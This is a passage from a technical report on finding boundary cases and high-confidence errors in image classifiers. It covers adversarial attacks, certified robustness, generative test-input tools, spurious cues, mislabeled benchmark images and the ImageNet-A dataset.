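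However, PGD can fail badly when the classifier is highly confident. If the true class has a probability very close to 1, the gradient of the usual loss is almost zero, and the computer may round it to exactly zero. PGD then has no direction to follow. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, showed this with a published CIFAR-10 classifier whose gradients were almost all zero. PGD was ineffective against it until they divided the logits by a constant. This division doesn't move the decision boundary, so the classifier had only looked robust.

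Their remedy is a loss that does not depend on the scale of the logits. For a correctly classified input, it is minus the gap between the top two logits, divided by the gap between the first and third. The loss is −3/5 = −0.6 for the logits 5, 2 and 0, and also for 50, 20 and 0. Their version of the attack, Auto-PGD, also replaces the fixed step size. It starts with steps of 2ε and checks its progress at set iterations. If fewer than three quarters of recent steps raised the loss, or if the best result has stopped improving, it halves the step size and restarts from the best point so far.

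AutoAttack combines four attacks:

- Auto-PGD with the usual loss
- Auto-PGD with the new loss, aimed at nine rival classes in turn
- FAB, which looks for the smallest perturbation that changes the answer
- Square Attack, which uses only the classifier's outputs and so doesn't depend on gradients

Attacks that don't use gradients matter because some defences make gradients useless without moving the boundary. Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 classifiers from 35 papers. In all but two cases it found a lower robust accuracy than the original paper reported, and for 13 classifiers the drop was more than ten percentage points.

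Much of the improvement came from the loss function. On 43 classifiers trained to resist L-infinity perturbations, average robust accuracy was 54.8% under the best fixed-step version of PGD with the usual loss and 48.5% under Auto-PGD with the new loss. The difference of about six points came from inputs near the boundary that the weaker search had missed.

RobustBench, a public leaderboard, applies AutoAttack to defended classifiers to make their scores comparable. *Reliable Robustness Evaluation via Automatically Constructed Attack Ensembles* (2022) counted more than 120 classifiers on the leaderboard, each with its accuracy under AutoAttack and a best-known estimate. If another attack has found more errors, the lower figure is the one to use. Croce and Hein themselves present AutoAttack as a minimum test for a new defence rather than the ultimate attack.

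### Distances from above and below

A successful attack gives an upper bound on the distance to the boundary, because the boundary can be no farther away than the perturbation the attack found. A failed attack does not show that the boundary is far away, so a tester who wants to show that an image is robustly correct needs a lower bound on the distance, known as a certificate.

Randomized smoothing provides one, though for a modified classifier. The smoothed classifier adds random Gaussian noise to the image many times, runs the original network on each noisy copy and returns the most frequent class. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved a tight guarantee for this procedure under the L2 norm. If the top class has probability $p_A$ under the noise and the runner-up has $p_B$, no perturbation shorter than

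$$R = \frac{\sigma}{2}\left(\Phi^{-1}(p_A) - \Phi^{-1}(p_B)\right)$$

can change the smoothed classifier's answer. Here σ is the standard deviation of the noise added to each input value, and $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations on the bell curve.

Suppose σ is 0.25 and the network gives the top class on 90% of the noisy copies and the runner-up on the other 10%. $\Phi^{-1}(0.9)$ is 1.28 and $\Phi^{-1}(0.1)$ is −1.28, so the radius is 0.125 × 2.56 = 0.32. In practice the tester estimates the two probabilities from a sample, so the guarantee is probabilistic, as *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) notes.

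If an attack on the same smoothed classifier finds a failing perturbation of length 0.5, the distance to the boundary is between 0.32 and 0.5. The image is then robustly correct for ε = 0.3 and a boundary case for ε = 0.6, but for ε = 0.4 the tester can't tell which it is. For a linear classifier, the certified radius equals the distance to the boundary. Point A is 0.1 from the boundary, so with σ = 0.25 about 65.5% of the noisy copies stay on the correct side, and the formula returns a radius of 0.1.

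Cohen and colleagues built an ImageNet classifier that was provably correct on 49% of test images under any perturbation with an L2 norm below 0.5. A perturbation of that size, spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, changes each value by only about a third of one step on the 0–255 scale. Changing every value by 8 steps (8/255) gives an L2 norm about 24 times as large. Croce and Hein judged in 2020 that certified defences could not yet compete with the best uncertified ones on CIFAR-10 when perturbations were large.

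### Why random noise is a poor test

Adding random noise to an input and checking whether the classifier's answer changes takes less computation than an attack, and the noise resembles what a bad camera might produce. But this method misses nearly all boundary cases, because a random step covers so little distance in any one direction.

Fawzi, Moosavi-Dezfooli and Frossard (2016), in *Robustness of classifiers*, proved that if the boundary is flat enough near the image, a perturbation in a random direction has to be about $\sqrt{d}$ times as long as the worst-case one to cross it, up to a constant factor, where $d$ is the number of input values. For a 32-by-32 colour image, $d$ is 3,072 and $\sqrt{d}$ is about 55.

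Suppose the boundary is 0.2 away from such an image in the L2 norm. A worst-case change of that length, spread evenly, alters each value by less than one step out of 255. Random noise would need a length of about 11 to reach the boundary, which would alter a typical value by about 51 steps and leave heavy grain visible all over the picture.

Fawzi and colleagues analysed the intermediate case, where an attacker chooses the worst perturbation within $m$ randomly chosen dimensions. The ratio is then $\sqrt{d/m}$. If $m$ is 1% of $d$, the ratio is only 10, so even this restricted search does much better than noise.

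Sutton, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers*, compared adversarial attacks with random noise on several image collections, including German road signs. They trained networks to tell two kinds of sign apart and found a successful attack on 77% of the test images. For each of these images, they then tried 2,000 random perturbations up to twice as long as the attack. At least one perturbation caused an error for 0.36% of the images. At five times the length the share was 5.1%, and at ten times it was 36%.

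The last figure is higher than a flat boundary would allow. The sign images have 2,700 values, so noise ten times as long as the true distance typically moves an image only a fifth of the way to a flat boundary. With 2,000 tries per image, fewer than one image in a thousand should have failed. Either the boundary curves towards many of these images, or the attack overestimated their distance. The ratio $\sqrt{d}$ is therefore more useful as a warning that noise tests can miss a nearby boundary than as a way to convert their results into distances.

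Sutton and colleagues conclude that using noise to certify robustness is inefficient too, because a tester might need exponentially many samples to see a single failure. That is a good objection when the noise is about as long as the attack, but randomized smoothing uses much longer noise. With σ = 0.25, the noise added to a 32-by-32 colour image has a typical length of about 14, over 40 times the certified radius of 0.32. At that length, failures are common enough to count. However, the network has to recognise very grainy images, and if it can't, the certified radius is small or the smoothed classifier's answer is wrong.

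### When almost every image is a boundary case

Defining corner cases as inputs near the decision boundary becomes less useful as search methods improve, because more inputs then qualify. Tao and colleagues found that every test image correctly classified by a CIFAR-10 network with ordinary training had a perturbation within 8/255 that made the network fail. *Adversarial Attacks and Defenses in Images, Graphs and Text* (2019) concludes from the DeepFool experiments that almost all test images lie very close to the boundary in common image classifiers. Sutton and colleagues could attack a ResNet-50 on 94% of ImageNet images. An engineer given a list of corner cases that contains the whole test set learns something about the network but not which images to look at.

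The proportion is sometimes lower. Sutton and colleagues' attack succeeded on only 53% of images in Fashion-MNIST, a dataset of small pictures of clothing, though a stronger attack might have found more. Networks trained on perturbed images also classify a substantial share of images correctly even under attack. But the objection still holds for an undefended network on a hard task.

An alternative is to rank images by their distance from the boundary instead of only checking whether each is within ε. An image that fails after a change of 0.01 deserves attention before one that fails at 0.3, even if both are within ε. Ranking is feasible even for large datasets, since DeepFool took about 0.8 seconds per image for GoogLeNet on a graphics card of its day, or about 11 hours for the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. However, attacks give only upper bounds on the distance, so the order can be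 wrong if the search overshoots on one image and not on another. Small differences in rank therefore mean little. Running several attacks and keeping the smallest perturbation for each image reduces this problem.

A tester could instead choose a smaller ε, which works if the application determines the limit. For example, rounding colour values to whole numbers shifts each by at most half a step, so an image is fragile if a change of 0.5/255 or less can alter its label. If the tester simply lowers ε until 5% of the images remain, it would be more accurate to report the result as a ranking with a cut-off.

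The third option is to allow only changes that could occur naturally, such as a shift in brightness, some blur or a slight rotation. Far fewer images will fail, and each failure is one that a user might encounter. A tester can also search these changes thoroughly because there are only a few to vary. However, this search can't establish the worst case. An image that keeps the same classification under every change in brightness can still be very close to the boundary in another direction, which matters if somebody might tamper with the input, including by physically altering a road sign.

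Ranking seems the best default, because it needs no extra computation once the attacks have run and doesn't rule out using the other two. None of the replies makes the count of boundary cases alone a good guide to individual images, but the count is still useful for comparing networks under the same norm, ε and attack.

### From altered images to new ones

All these searches stay close to images that the tester already has. If the test set doesn't include a digit 5 with an unusually long tail, a perturbation of 8/255 won't create one. Software engineers have therefore built test generators that produce new images near the boundary.

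The early tools still changed pixels. *When and Why Test Generators for Deep Learning Produce Invalid Inputs* (Riccio and Tonella, 2022) describes one of them, DeepXplore, which brightens or darkens an image, covers part of it with a small patch, or blacks out random squares. It selects changes that both cause errors and activate neurons that other tests left inactive. Because it works by altering existing images, it can't produce inputs that differ much from them.

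DeepJanus changes a description of the picture instead of its pixels. It converts a handwritten digit into a curve defined by control points, moves the points slightly and redraws the digit. It looks for pairs of similar digits on which the classifier behaves differently, so that the boundary runs between them. The method needs a suitable description of the subject, and nobody has found one that works for complex photographs.

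Sinvad gets around this with a variational autoencoder (VAE), a network that learns to compress images into a short list of numbers, called the latent vector, and to rebuild the images from it. Sinvad adds random noise to the latent vector and keeps the changes that bring the classifier closer to an error. Small changes to the vector can alter the shape or style of the whole image, but each number may affect several features at once, which makes the result hard to control.

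### How Mimicry finds the boundary

In *Targeted Deep Learning System Boundary Testing*, Weißl, Abdellatif and colleagues (2025) introduced Mimicry to direct the search. It uses StyleGAN, an image generator trained against a second network, which is trained to distinguish generated images from real ones. StyleGAN's latent vector has a separate part for each layer of the generator. In the version they describe, the first three layers mostly control shape and perspective, the next four control texture and finer structure, and the rest control colour.

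To find a boundary input for the digit 5, Mimicry proceeds as follows:

1. It draws a random latent vector for the class 5 and generates the image. If the classifier doesn't answer 5, it draws again.
2. It looks up the second most probable class, say 6, and draws a latent vector for that class.
3. It mixes the two vectors layer by layer, $w' = \kappa w_5 + (1-\kappa) w_6$, with a separate weight κ for each layer. One mixture might take most of its shape from the 5 and its stroke texture from the 6.
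4. It generates the mixed image, reads the classifier's probabilities and scores how far they are from equal.
5. An evolutionary algorithm keeps the better sets of weights, varies them and repeats, with a budget of 15,000 classifier predictions per boundary input.

With one rival class, the score to minimise is

$$\frac{|p_5 - p_6|}{p_5 + p_6}$$

Probabilities of 0.70 and 0.20 give 0.56, while 0.48 and 0.46 give 0.02. A second objective rewards mixing weights that differ from earlier ones, to keep the search from converging on one solution. Mimicry needs only the classifier's output probabilities, not its gradients, but it also requires a StyleGAN already trained on the same kind of images.

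The second most probable class is a sensible first target, though it is not always the nearest, as the 30 sign example showed. Mimicry can switch targets during the search if another class turns out to be closer.

Weißl and colleagues measure "boundary distance" in probabilities rather than pixels, as the distance between the classifier's output and an even split between two classes. This distance depends on how confident the network is in general. Point A's probabilities of 0.62 and 0.38 are 0.17 away from an even split. Multiplying the weights by ten changes them to 0.993 and 0.007, which is 0.70 away, although A hasn't moved relative to the boundary. The measure works for comparing tools on the same classifier, but it can't show that one classifier's boundary is closer to its images than another's.

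They compared the three tools on five datasets: MNIST, Fashion-MNIST, SVHN (house numbers), CIFAR-10 and ten classes of ImageNet. By this measure, Mimicry's images were closest to the boundary on all five, although its lead over Sinvad on MNIST was not statistically significant. They also counted "escapes", images whose original class was no longer among the classifier's top two. About 20 people per dataset said which classes they could recognise in ten images from each tool. The table gives percentages in the order Mimicry / Sinvad / DeepJanus.

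| Collection | Escapes | Valid | Original class recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 0 / 1 / 2 | 97 / 79 / 83 | 46 / 36 / 69 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0 / 5 / 13 | 94 / 76 / 82 | 42 / 27 / 27 |
| SVHN | 1 / 23 / 28 | 87 / 67 / 79 | 24 / 13 / 33 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0 / 30 / – | 80 / 59 / – | 47 / 26 / – |
| ImageNet | 7 / 59 / – | 71 / 71 / – | 19 / 24 / – |

Mimicry has the fewest escapes throughout, and people nearly always recognised its digits and clothes as belonging to the task. It is slower than Sinvad, taking about 80 seconds on the small images, where Sinvad takes 3 to 5, and nearly seven minutes on ImageNet, where Sinvad takes 8 seconds. The last column is worrying because Mimicry started every search from an image of a known class, but people recognised that class less than half the time.

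### If people can't tell either

On MNIST, people saw the original digit in 46% of the answers about Mimicry's images and the target digit in 42%. If an image is halfway between a 5 and a 6, and people split evenly over it, a classifier that gives each digit a probability of 0.5 describes the image correctly. Neither digit would be a wrong output, so the image isn't evidence of a fault. It also isn't a boundary case as this report defines the term, because the classifier must answer a boundary case correctly, which requires the image to have a true label.

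Ambiguous images are almost bound to turn up when a tool mixes two classes until the classifier gives both about the same score. Any classifier that gives different answers for a 5 and a 6 has to change its answer somewhere between them, and a good one changes it about where people do, among the ambiguous images. The boundary is misplaced if it runs through images that people agree on.

The percentages could be the same whether people were divided over every image or all saw a 5 in half of the images and a 6 in the other half. In the second case, the classifier has trouble with images that are clear to people, which would be a weakness. Testers therefore need to know how much people agree on each image. If nine out of ten people see a 5 and the classifier labels the image a 6, it has made an error. If it gives 5 a probability of 0.51, its label is correct, but it came close to an error on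 a clear image.

The number of "misclassifications" a tool reports is usually based on the assumption that each generated image kept its original class. Riccio and Tonella tested this assumption with 220 people and five tools. They started every digit search from a 5, and two people judged each image. The table shows the results for three of the tools, excluding images on which the two judges disagreed. The second percentage in each cell is the share of valid images in which people still saw the original class.

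| Tool | MNIST: valid, label kept | SVHN: valid, label kept | ImageNet pizza: valid, label kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepXplore | 81%, 92% | 77%, 79% | 90%, 94% |
| Sinvad | 100%, 58% | 90%, 9% | 60%, 83% |
| DeepJanus | 100%, 93% | 61%, 9% | – |

Counting generated images without checking them can be misleading, as Sinvad's house numbers show. The tool produced 100 images that the classifier no longer read as a 5. The two judges agreed that 67 of them were house numbers, but still saw a 5 in only about six. In most of the others, the tool had drawn a different digit, which the classifier may well have read correctly. DeepXplore preserved the true label far more often because its small pixel changes stayed close to the original image.

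Automatic checks can't yet replace human judgment of the images. Riccio and Tonella tried two validators that reject images unlike the training data, and these agreed with people on 78% of the images. One of them accepted only 35% of DeepXplore's MNIST images, while people accepted 81%. Neither validator checks whether an image still matches its original label, so a 5 that has been changed into a typical 6 passes.

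### Generators that keep the label

Better image generators could help, because they can change a picture without spoiling it. In *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*, Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) ran the same search with VAEs, generative adversarial networks (GANs, the family that includes StyleGAN) and diffusion models, which produce an image by gradually removing noise. They had 364 people judge the results, with two judges per image. For the larger of the two step sizes they tried, the table shows how many of the "misclassified" images were real errors, meaning that the judges found the image valid and still saw the original class.

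| Task | VAE | GAN | Diffusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 36 of 99 | 42 of 96 | 12 of 87 |
| SVHN | 8 of 66 | 15 of 83 | 4 of 95 |
| CIFAR-10 | 4 of 39 | 5 of 69 | 37 of 87 |
| ImageNet teddy bear | 9 of 14 | 23 of 85 | 46 of 87 |
| ImageNet pizza | 15 of 25 | 44 of 99 | 63 of 73 |

Diffusion models produced the most confirmed errors on photographs but performed worst on digits. The authors suggest that their diffusion model, adapted from one trained on colour pictures, had trouble adjusting to greyscale ones. A tester with simple images may be better off with an older generator that needs much less computation. Even the best results here still need a human check, except perhaps those for images of pizza.

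Two studies from 2026 try to raise these rates. Merabishvili, Weißl and Stocco (2026), in *Latent Regularization in Generative Test Input Generation*, use truncation, which moves a latent vector $w$ towards the average vector $\bar w$:

$$w' = \bar w + \psi\,(w - \bar w)$$

With ψ = 1 the vector doesn't change, and with ψ = 0.6 it moves 40% of the way to the average. Images near the average look more typical but also more alike. For each setting, two people judged whether 25 images that had changed the classifier's answer were still valid examples of their original class. On MNIST, 11 of the 25 were judged valid without truncation and 20 at ψ = 0.6. On CIFAR-10 the number rose from 13 to 17, and on Fashion-MNIST 23 were judged valid without truncation.

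With samples this small, the best value of ψ is uncertain. On MNIST, 16 images passed at 0.8, 14 at 0.7 and 17 at 0.5. An adaptive version, which lowers ψ only as far as each image requires, may be more useful. On MNIST it needed 161 starting vectors to produce 25 images, compared with 504 without truncation, and 15 of the 25 passed.

*HyperNet-Adaptation for Diffusion-Based Test Case Generation* (Weissl, Riccio and colleagues, 2026) presents HyNeA, which steers a diffusion model with gradients. HyNeA generates an image, has the classifier label it, and then adjusts a small auxiliary network so that the next version moves towards a chosen wrong class while changing as few pixels as possible. The search stops at the first misclassification, so the image should be not far beyond the boundary. On ImageNet, with one of the classifiers, HyNeA needed about 25 classifier evaluations per image and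 Mimicry needed roughly 2,500, but the running times were similar, at 94 seconds for HyNeA and 109 for Mimicry.

People said that 79% of HyNeA's images still showed the original class, compared with 29% for Mimicry and 46% for GIFTbench, another diffusion-based tool. Only 20 people gave usable answers, and GIFTbench covered two of the ten classes. The comparison also replaced Mimicry's search for equal probabilities with HyNeA's own objectives, so it doesn't show how well Mimicry works as designed. Part of HyNeA's advantage probably comes from its penalty on changed pixels, which keeps the new image close to one whose class is already clear. The penalty makes it easier to trust that the misclassifications HyNeA finds are real errors, but it also makes the changes more like the small perturbations that test generators were meant to go beyond.

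## Finding inputs that are misclassified with high confidence

Adversarial attacks and test generators normally start from an input that the classifier gets right. If the classifier gets the starting image wrong, the search algorithm of Maryam and colleagues stops and returns nothing. This is reasonable for a tool designed to find small changes that cause errors, but it discards the misclassified inputs that a tester looking for confident outliers needs.

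Running an attack on such an image doesn't expose the error either, because an attack can estimate how far the image is from the decision boundary but not which side it belongs on. To find the error, the tester has to know the true label, as with points A and B in the three-point example.

Labelling takes people's time, so it helps to know where confident errors are likely to occur.

### Misleading cues

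A classifier learns whatever features separate the classes in its training images, even features unrelated to the object. In *Natural Adversarial Examples*, Hendrycks, Zhao and colleagues (2019) looked through tens of thousands of photographs that ImageNet classifiers had misclassified. The classifiers seemed to associate snow with shovels, wood with nails, and hummingbird feeders with hummingbirds.

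Such a cue can produce high confidence because training reinforced it. If shovels appear in snow far more often than other objects do, a network can lower its training loss by raising the logit for "shovel" when it detects snow. A photograph of another object in deep snow, without a shovel, may then get a high shovel logit.

Looking at errors can suggest which cue misled the classifier, but a better test is to change that cue and leave everything else the same. Hendrycks and colleagues show an image that a classifier wrongly labelled "banana" with high confidence. When they changed the colours, the classifier labelled it correctly. Other errors have no such simple explanation. For pictures of a swimming alligator, the predicted labels included cliff, lynx and fox squirrel.

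### Rare subgroups

A cue that works for nearly all the training images fails on the exceptions. *Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a classifier trained on black dogs and on white and brown cats. The classifier labels a white dog as a cat with high confidence.

Adding a few white dogs to the training data might not help much. Suppose there are 1,000 dogs, ten of them white and the rest black, and 1,000 cats, none of them black. A classifier that calls every black animal a dog and every other animal a cat classifies 99.5% of these images correctly but gets every white dog wrong. It also scores 99.5% on a test set with the same proportions, so the problem shows up only if the tester scores white dogs separately. A large network may memorise the ten white dogs, which removes the training errors but doesn't necessarily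 help it recognise new white dogs. Whether white dogs are out-of-distribution is a matter of degree, since the training data contain some.

Whole classes can be rare too. Chibane, George and colleagues (2025) note in *Calibration improves detection of mislabeled examples* that classifiers trained on unbalanced data are often underconfident about rare classes and overconfident about common ones. A classifier can therefore easily give a confident wrong answer for an image from a rare class that resembles a common one.

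### Classes missing from the training data

Networks with ordinary training often give high confidence to inputs that belong to none of their classes. Softmax has to divide the whole probability among the listed classes, but a network with ten classes could still give each one 0.1 when the object is unfamiliar. *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data* (Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf, 2018) describes a network trained on CIFAR-10, whose ten classes are all animals and vehicles. Its mean confidence was 0.95 on CIFAR-10 test images and still 0.80 on house numbers, where every possible answer was wrong. A network trained on handwritten digits had a mean confidence of 0.82 on handwritten letters. Some of that confidence is understandable because some letters look like digits, as O looks like 0, but house numbers don't look like animals or vehicles.

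Hendrycks and colleagues built a test set for this kind of failure, ImageNet-O. They took images from a larger collection, using only classes outside the usual 1,000 ImageNet classes. They kept the images to which a ResNet-50 gave high confidence, then selected clear pictures by hand. The set has 2,000 images, some from classes closely related to the usual ones. For example, the usual classes include triceratops but not *Tyrannosaurus rex*.

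They then checked whether low confidence could distinguish these images from ordinary ones. They measured this by the area under the precision-recall curve, on which random guessing scores about 16.7% and a perfect detector scores 100%. A ResNet-50 scored 16.2%. Because they had chosen the images for a ResNet-50's high confidence on them, this result shows how badly confidence can fail as a warning but doesn't measure how often it fails. The largest improvement they report came from a vision transformer, which has a quite different design but still scored only 24.8%.

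### Arbitrarily high confidence far from the data

For one large family of networks, Hein and colleagues proved that confidence approaches 1 as inputs move away from the training data in almost any direction. The family consists of networks built from linear operations and the ReLU function, which leaves positive numbers unchanged and replaces negative ones with zero. Such a network is piecewise affine. It divides the input space into finitely many regions with flat sides, and within region $l$ the logits are

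$$f(x) = V^l x + a^l$$

where the matrix $V^l$ has one row per class and $a^l$ is a list of constants.

The theorem requires that no $V^l$ has two identical rows. Then for almost every input $x$, and for any $\eta > 0$ however small, there is a scaling factor $\alpha > 0$ and a class $k$ such that

$$\frac{e^{f_k(\alpha x)}}{\sum_j e^{f_j(\alpha x)}} \geq 1 - \eta$$

and this probability tends to 1 as α grows. "Almost every" means that the exceptions form a set of zero volume.

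The proof follows the ray from the origin through $x$. The regions are convex, so the ray cannot leave one and return to it. There are finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one of them. In that region every logit changes at a constant rate as α grows. Because the rows of $V^l$ all differ, one class almost always has the highest rate. The difference between its logit and every other logit grows without limit, so its softmax probability approaches 1.

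Point A from the earlier example, at (0.5, −0.25), has a score of 0.5 and a confidence of 0.62. Multiplying both of its values by 20 gives (10, −5), with a score of 3 × 10 − 4 × 5 = 10 and a confidence of 0.99995. Point B, which the classifier gets wrong, has a score of −10 after the same scaling. If its true class is still positive, the classifier now makes the same error with near certainty.

Temperature scaling can't prevent this. If all the logits are divided by 10, α just has to be larger to reach the same confidence. Hein and colleagues also consider it hardly imaginable that a normally trained network would violate the condition on the rows. But they proved that radial basis function networks, whose scores depend on the distance to stored training points, avoid the effect because they give every class nearly the same probability far from those points.

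The theorem's main limitation is that it doesn't apply directly to image classifiers, because pixel values have a maximum and an image can't be scaled indefinitely. Hein and colleagues therefore tested its relevance by experiment. They multiplied random-noise images by increasing factors until the network's confidence reached 99.9%. The median factor was 1.5 for the digit network and 8.1 for the CIFAR-10 network. When they cut the pixel values back to the permitted range, over 98% of the images still had a confidence above 95% on both networks. At a factor of 8.1, though, most values are cut to the maximum, so these images are nearly white.

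The theorem shows that a ReLU network's confidence does not reliably show whether an input is unfamiliar. It is less useful for explaining errors on real photographs, because a foreign road sign, for example, has a different design from the training signs but is not eight times as bright. The theorem also doesn't cover vision transformers, which are not piecewise affine.

### Errors that are only wrong labels

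Testing software counts an error whenever the classifier's answer differs from the recorded label. If the label is wrong, the software counts a correct, confident answer as a high-confidence misclassification.

Wrong labels are common even in the best-known test set. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, relabelled all 50,000 images in ImageNet's validation set and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong. Nearly 1,900 images contain no object from any of the 1,000 classes, so no answer could be right. A third of all images show objects from more than one class, although the original label names only one. Some mistakes are obvious, such as a suspension bridge labelled "pier", but others take research to correct. To fix the label of a sidewinder recorded as a Saharan horned viper, the team traced the photograph to a wildlife biologist in Utah.

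Wrong labels can also hide errors, because a test counts a classifier's answer as correct when it matches a wrong label. EVA-02, a network trained on ImageNet's labels, was right about 91.5% of the images with a single correct label, compared with 77.9% for the general-purpose model GPT-5.4. But on the subset of these images whose original label was wrong, EVA-02 was right only 36% of the time and GPT-5.4 46%. EVA-02 had probably learned some of the patterns in the dataset's labelling mistakes. A tester who checks only the apparent errors will miss the hidden ones, so it is worth checking a random sample of the apparent successes too.

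A common way to find labels worth checking is to train a model on the data and flag the labels to which it gives a low probability, but this can single out rare classes unfairly. Chibane and colleagues illustrate the problem with two groups of points, one containing 90% of the data and the other 10%, with five wrong labels in each. The ten labels to which an uncalibrated model gave the lowest probability were all in the small group. After calibration, the ten came from both groups. Their larger tests used text and tabular data, so they don't show how much calibration helps with images.

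When a model's high-confidence prediction contradicts a label, the tester is trying to determine which is wrong, and the confidence can't settle this even if the model is calibrated. In an earlier study that Volkov and colleagues describe, annotators reviewed difficult images on which GPT-4o's answers had differed from their labels. They accepted its answer or added it to their own in about half of the cases, and left their labels unchanged in the rest.

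### A search procedure

These causes suggest an order of work:

1. Draw a random sample of the inputs that the classifier will meet in use, and have people label them without seeing its answers.
2. Run the classifier and sort its errors by confidence, highest first.
3. Have somebody else check the labels of the most confident errors. Set aside any image whose label was wrong or that people can't agree on.
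4. Group the remaining errors by features they share, such as the background, the weather, the camera or the type of object.
5. Collect or generate more images with each shared feature, label them and measure the error rate.

Suppose a tester labels 2,000 photographs of road signs. The classifier's output differs from the label on 100 of them, 20 with a confidence above 0.95. The tester rechecks those 20 and finds that eight were mislabeled, which leaves 12 confident errors, or 0.6% of the sample. Five of the 12 show signs partly covered by snow, although only 40 of the 2,000 photographs do. The tester then photographs another 200 snow-covered signs, and the classifier gets 30 of them (15%) wrong with high confidence, which is 25 times the rate in the original sample.

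The proportion of errors that show snow has to be compared with the proportion of snowy photographs in the whole sample. If 800 of the 2,000 photographs had shown snow, about five of the 12 errors would be expected to show it by chance. The 200 new photographs also have to include any snow-covered signs that the classifier gets right, because collecting only further failures would confirm the problem without showing how common it is.

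Step 3 comes before step 4 because wrong labels also follow patterns. Annotators who confuse two species of snake will do so repeatedly, and the resulting apparent errors form a group that is not caused by the classifier.

### Unknown unknowns

A random sample contains few examples of anything rare, so the tester may never see a snow-covered sign. Research on "unknown unknowns" explores other ways to find such inputs. Attenberg, Ipeirotis and Provost (2015), in *Beat the Machine*, use the term for errors that a model makes with high confidence, and "known unknowns" for inputs on which its low confidence already gives a warning. They set up a game in which people looked for web pages that a classifier would get wrong, and paid more for errors made with higher confidence.

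People can draw on knowledge that is in neither the classifier nor its training data. For example, someone who has driven abroad can think of foreign signs to try. However, the results don't measure how often the classifier fails. Players could submit 500 confident errors whether it fails on one input in 50 or one in 50,000. Players may also keep reusing a trick that works, so a tester has to reward varied errors as well as confident ones.

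Lakkaraju and colleagues partly automated the choice of inputs to label. Their method divides inputs on which the classifier is confident into groups with similar features. A person then labels a few inputs at a time, and a multi-armed bandit algorithm decides which group the next ones should come from. It chooses mostly from groups that have already produced errors but keeps trying the others in case they contain more. The method works if confident errors cluster in some groups, as with the white dogs, but it can do no better than random sampling if they are spread evenly.

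Other tools search for failing subgroups in data that people have already labelled. Domino, which Eyuboglu, Varma and colleagues introduced in 2022, represents each image with features from a model trained on both images and text. It groups images with similar features, true labels and classifier predictions, so a cluster might contain similar images that the classifier gets wrong in the same way. It then suggests a description of the cluster in words. In tests where the researchers knew the failing subgroup in advance, Domino found it in 36% of 1,235 cases, 12 percentage points more than earlier methods. Such a tool can give a tester ideas, but an empty result does not show that there are no failing subgroups.

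A tool that examines many groups will also find some that look bad by luck. Suppose a classifier has an error rate of 5% everywhere, and a tool examines 1,000 separate groups of 20 images. In about 16 of them, the classifier will get at least four images wrong by chance, an apparent error rate of 20% or more. Testing the suspected group on new images, the last step of the procedure, guards against this.

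### Changing one feature at a time

Image generators offer another way to find misleading cues. *Feature-Aware Test Generation for Deep Learning Models* (Chen, Weissl and Stocco, 2026) presents Detect, which, like the boundary generator Mimicry, uses StyleGAN. Detect adjusts one of StyleGAN's internal controls at a time. In a picture of a face, one control might add glasses and another might change the eyebrows.

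They call a feature relevant if changing it can change the true label, and irrelevant if it never does. For a classifier that detects glasses, the glasses are relevant and the eyebrows aren't. An irrelevant feature is spurious if there are two images $x$ and $x'$ that differ only in that feature and for which

$$|F_t(x') - F_t(x)| > \tau$$

where $F_t$ is the logit of the target class $t$ and τ is a threshold that the tester sets.

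Detect first generates an image and estimates which controls affect the target logit most. It changes each of these controls in the direction that lowers the classifier's confidence, and keeps the changes that shift the output by more than a threshold. Detect then uses a vision-language model to identify what has visibly changed and whether the change matters for the task. If it doesn't matter, Detect reports a spurious feature. If it does, Detect adjusts the change further to produce a test near the decision boundary.

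For the glasses classifier, changes to the eyebrows, facial expression or sunlight lowered the confidence, and some caused wrong answers. Across their experiments, Chen and colleagues found that convolutional networks (the family that includes ResNet) with all layers trained for the task tended to rely on local details that often occur with the target. Transformers trained with weaker supervision tended to rely on global features such as the surroundings.

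A spurious feature in this sense may not cause an error. If the right class has a logit of 12 and the next class 3, a drop from 12 to 9 may exceed the threshold and still leave the answer correct. Detect also searches for low confidence in the right class, not for high confidence in a wrong one. Its results are therefore most useful as hypotheses for the last step of the search procedure. For example, if sunlight affects a glasses classifier, the tester can collect real photographs of faces in strong sunlight and see how often the classifier fails. Detect requires a StyleGAN trained on the same kind of images, and its controls don't separate features perfectly, so adding glasses may also slightly change the shading around the eyes.

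### ImageNet-A

Hendrycks and colleagues built ImageNet-A, the best-known collection of unaltered images that classifiers get wrong. They chose 200 ImageNet classes that are hard to confuse, so that mistakes would be serious, like taking a Persian cat for a candle. They then downloaded photographs of these classes from iNaturalist, Flickr and DuckDuckGo and ran two ResNet-50s on ten crops of each. They removed a photograph if either network classified any crop correctly or gave the correct class a confidence above 15%. They also kept at most 15 photographs for each confusion, such as Persian cat with lynx. Finally, they picked clear images of a single class by hand.

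The selection for dragonflies started with 81,413 photographs. The two networks failed on 8,925 of these, the limit on repeated confusions reduced them to 1,452, and the final selection contained 80. The whole set has 7,500 images.

ImageNet-A's filter required low confidence in the right class but not high confidence in a wrong one, so the dataset may include low-confidence errors. An image could pass with 10% on the right class and 20% on the top class. *Rethinking Natural Adversarial Examples for Classification Models* (2021) describes the filter as removing low-confidence errors, but the original paper describes no such step. A tester who wants confident errors from ImageNet-A has to run the classifier and sort its errors by confidence.

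A ResNet-50 that Hendrycks and colleagues trained from scratch classified 2.17% of the ImageNet-A images correctly. Ordinary classifiers usually reach at least 90% on normal ImageNet pictures of the same classes, and the team estimated that people would get about 90% of ImageNet-A right. A network trained on perturbed images to resist adversarial attacks scored 1.68%, so moving the boundary away from familiar images didn't reduce these errors. Training on 80% of ImageNet-A didn't clearly improve accuracy on the other 20%, perhaps because the limit on repeated confusions left few patterns to learn. More varied training images and newer network designs did help, and a vision transformer called DeiT-base reached 28.2%.

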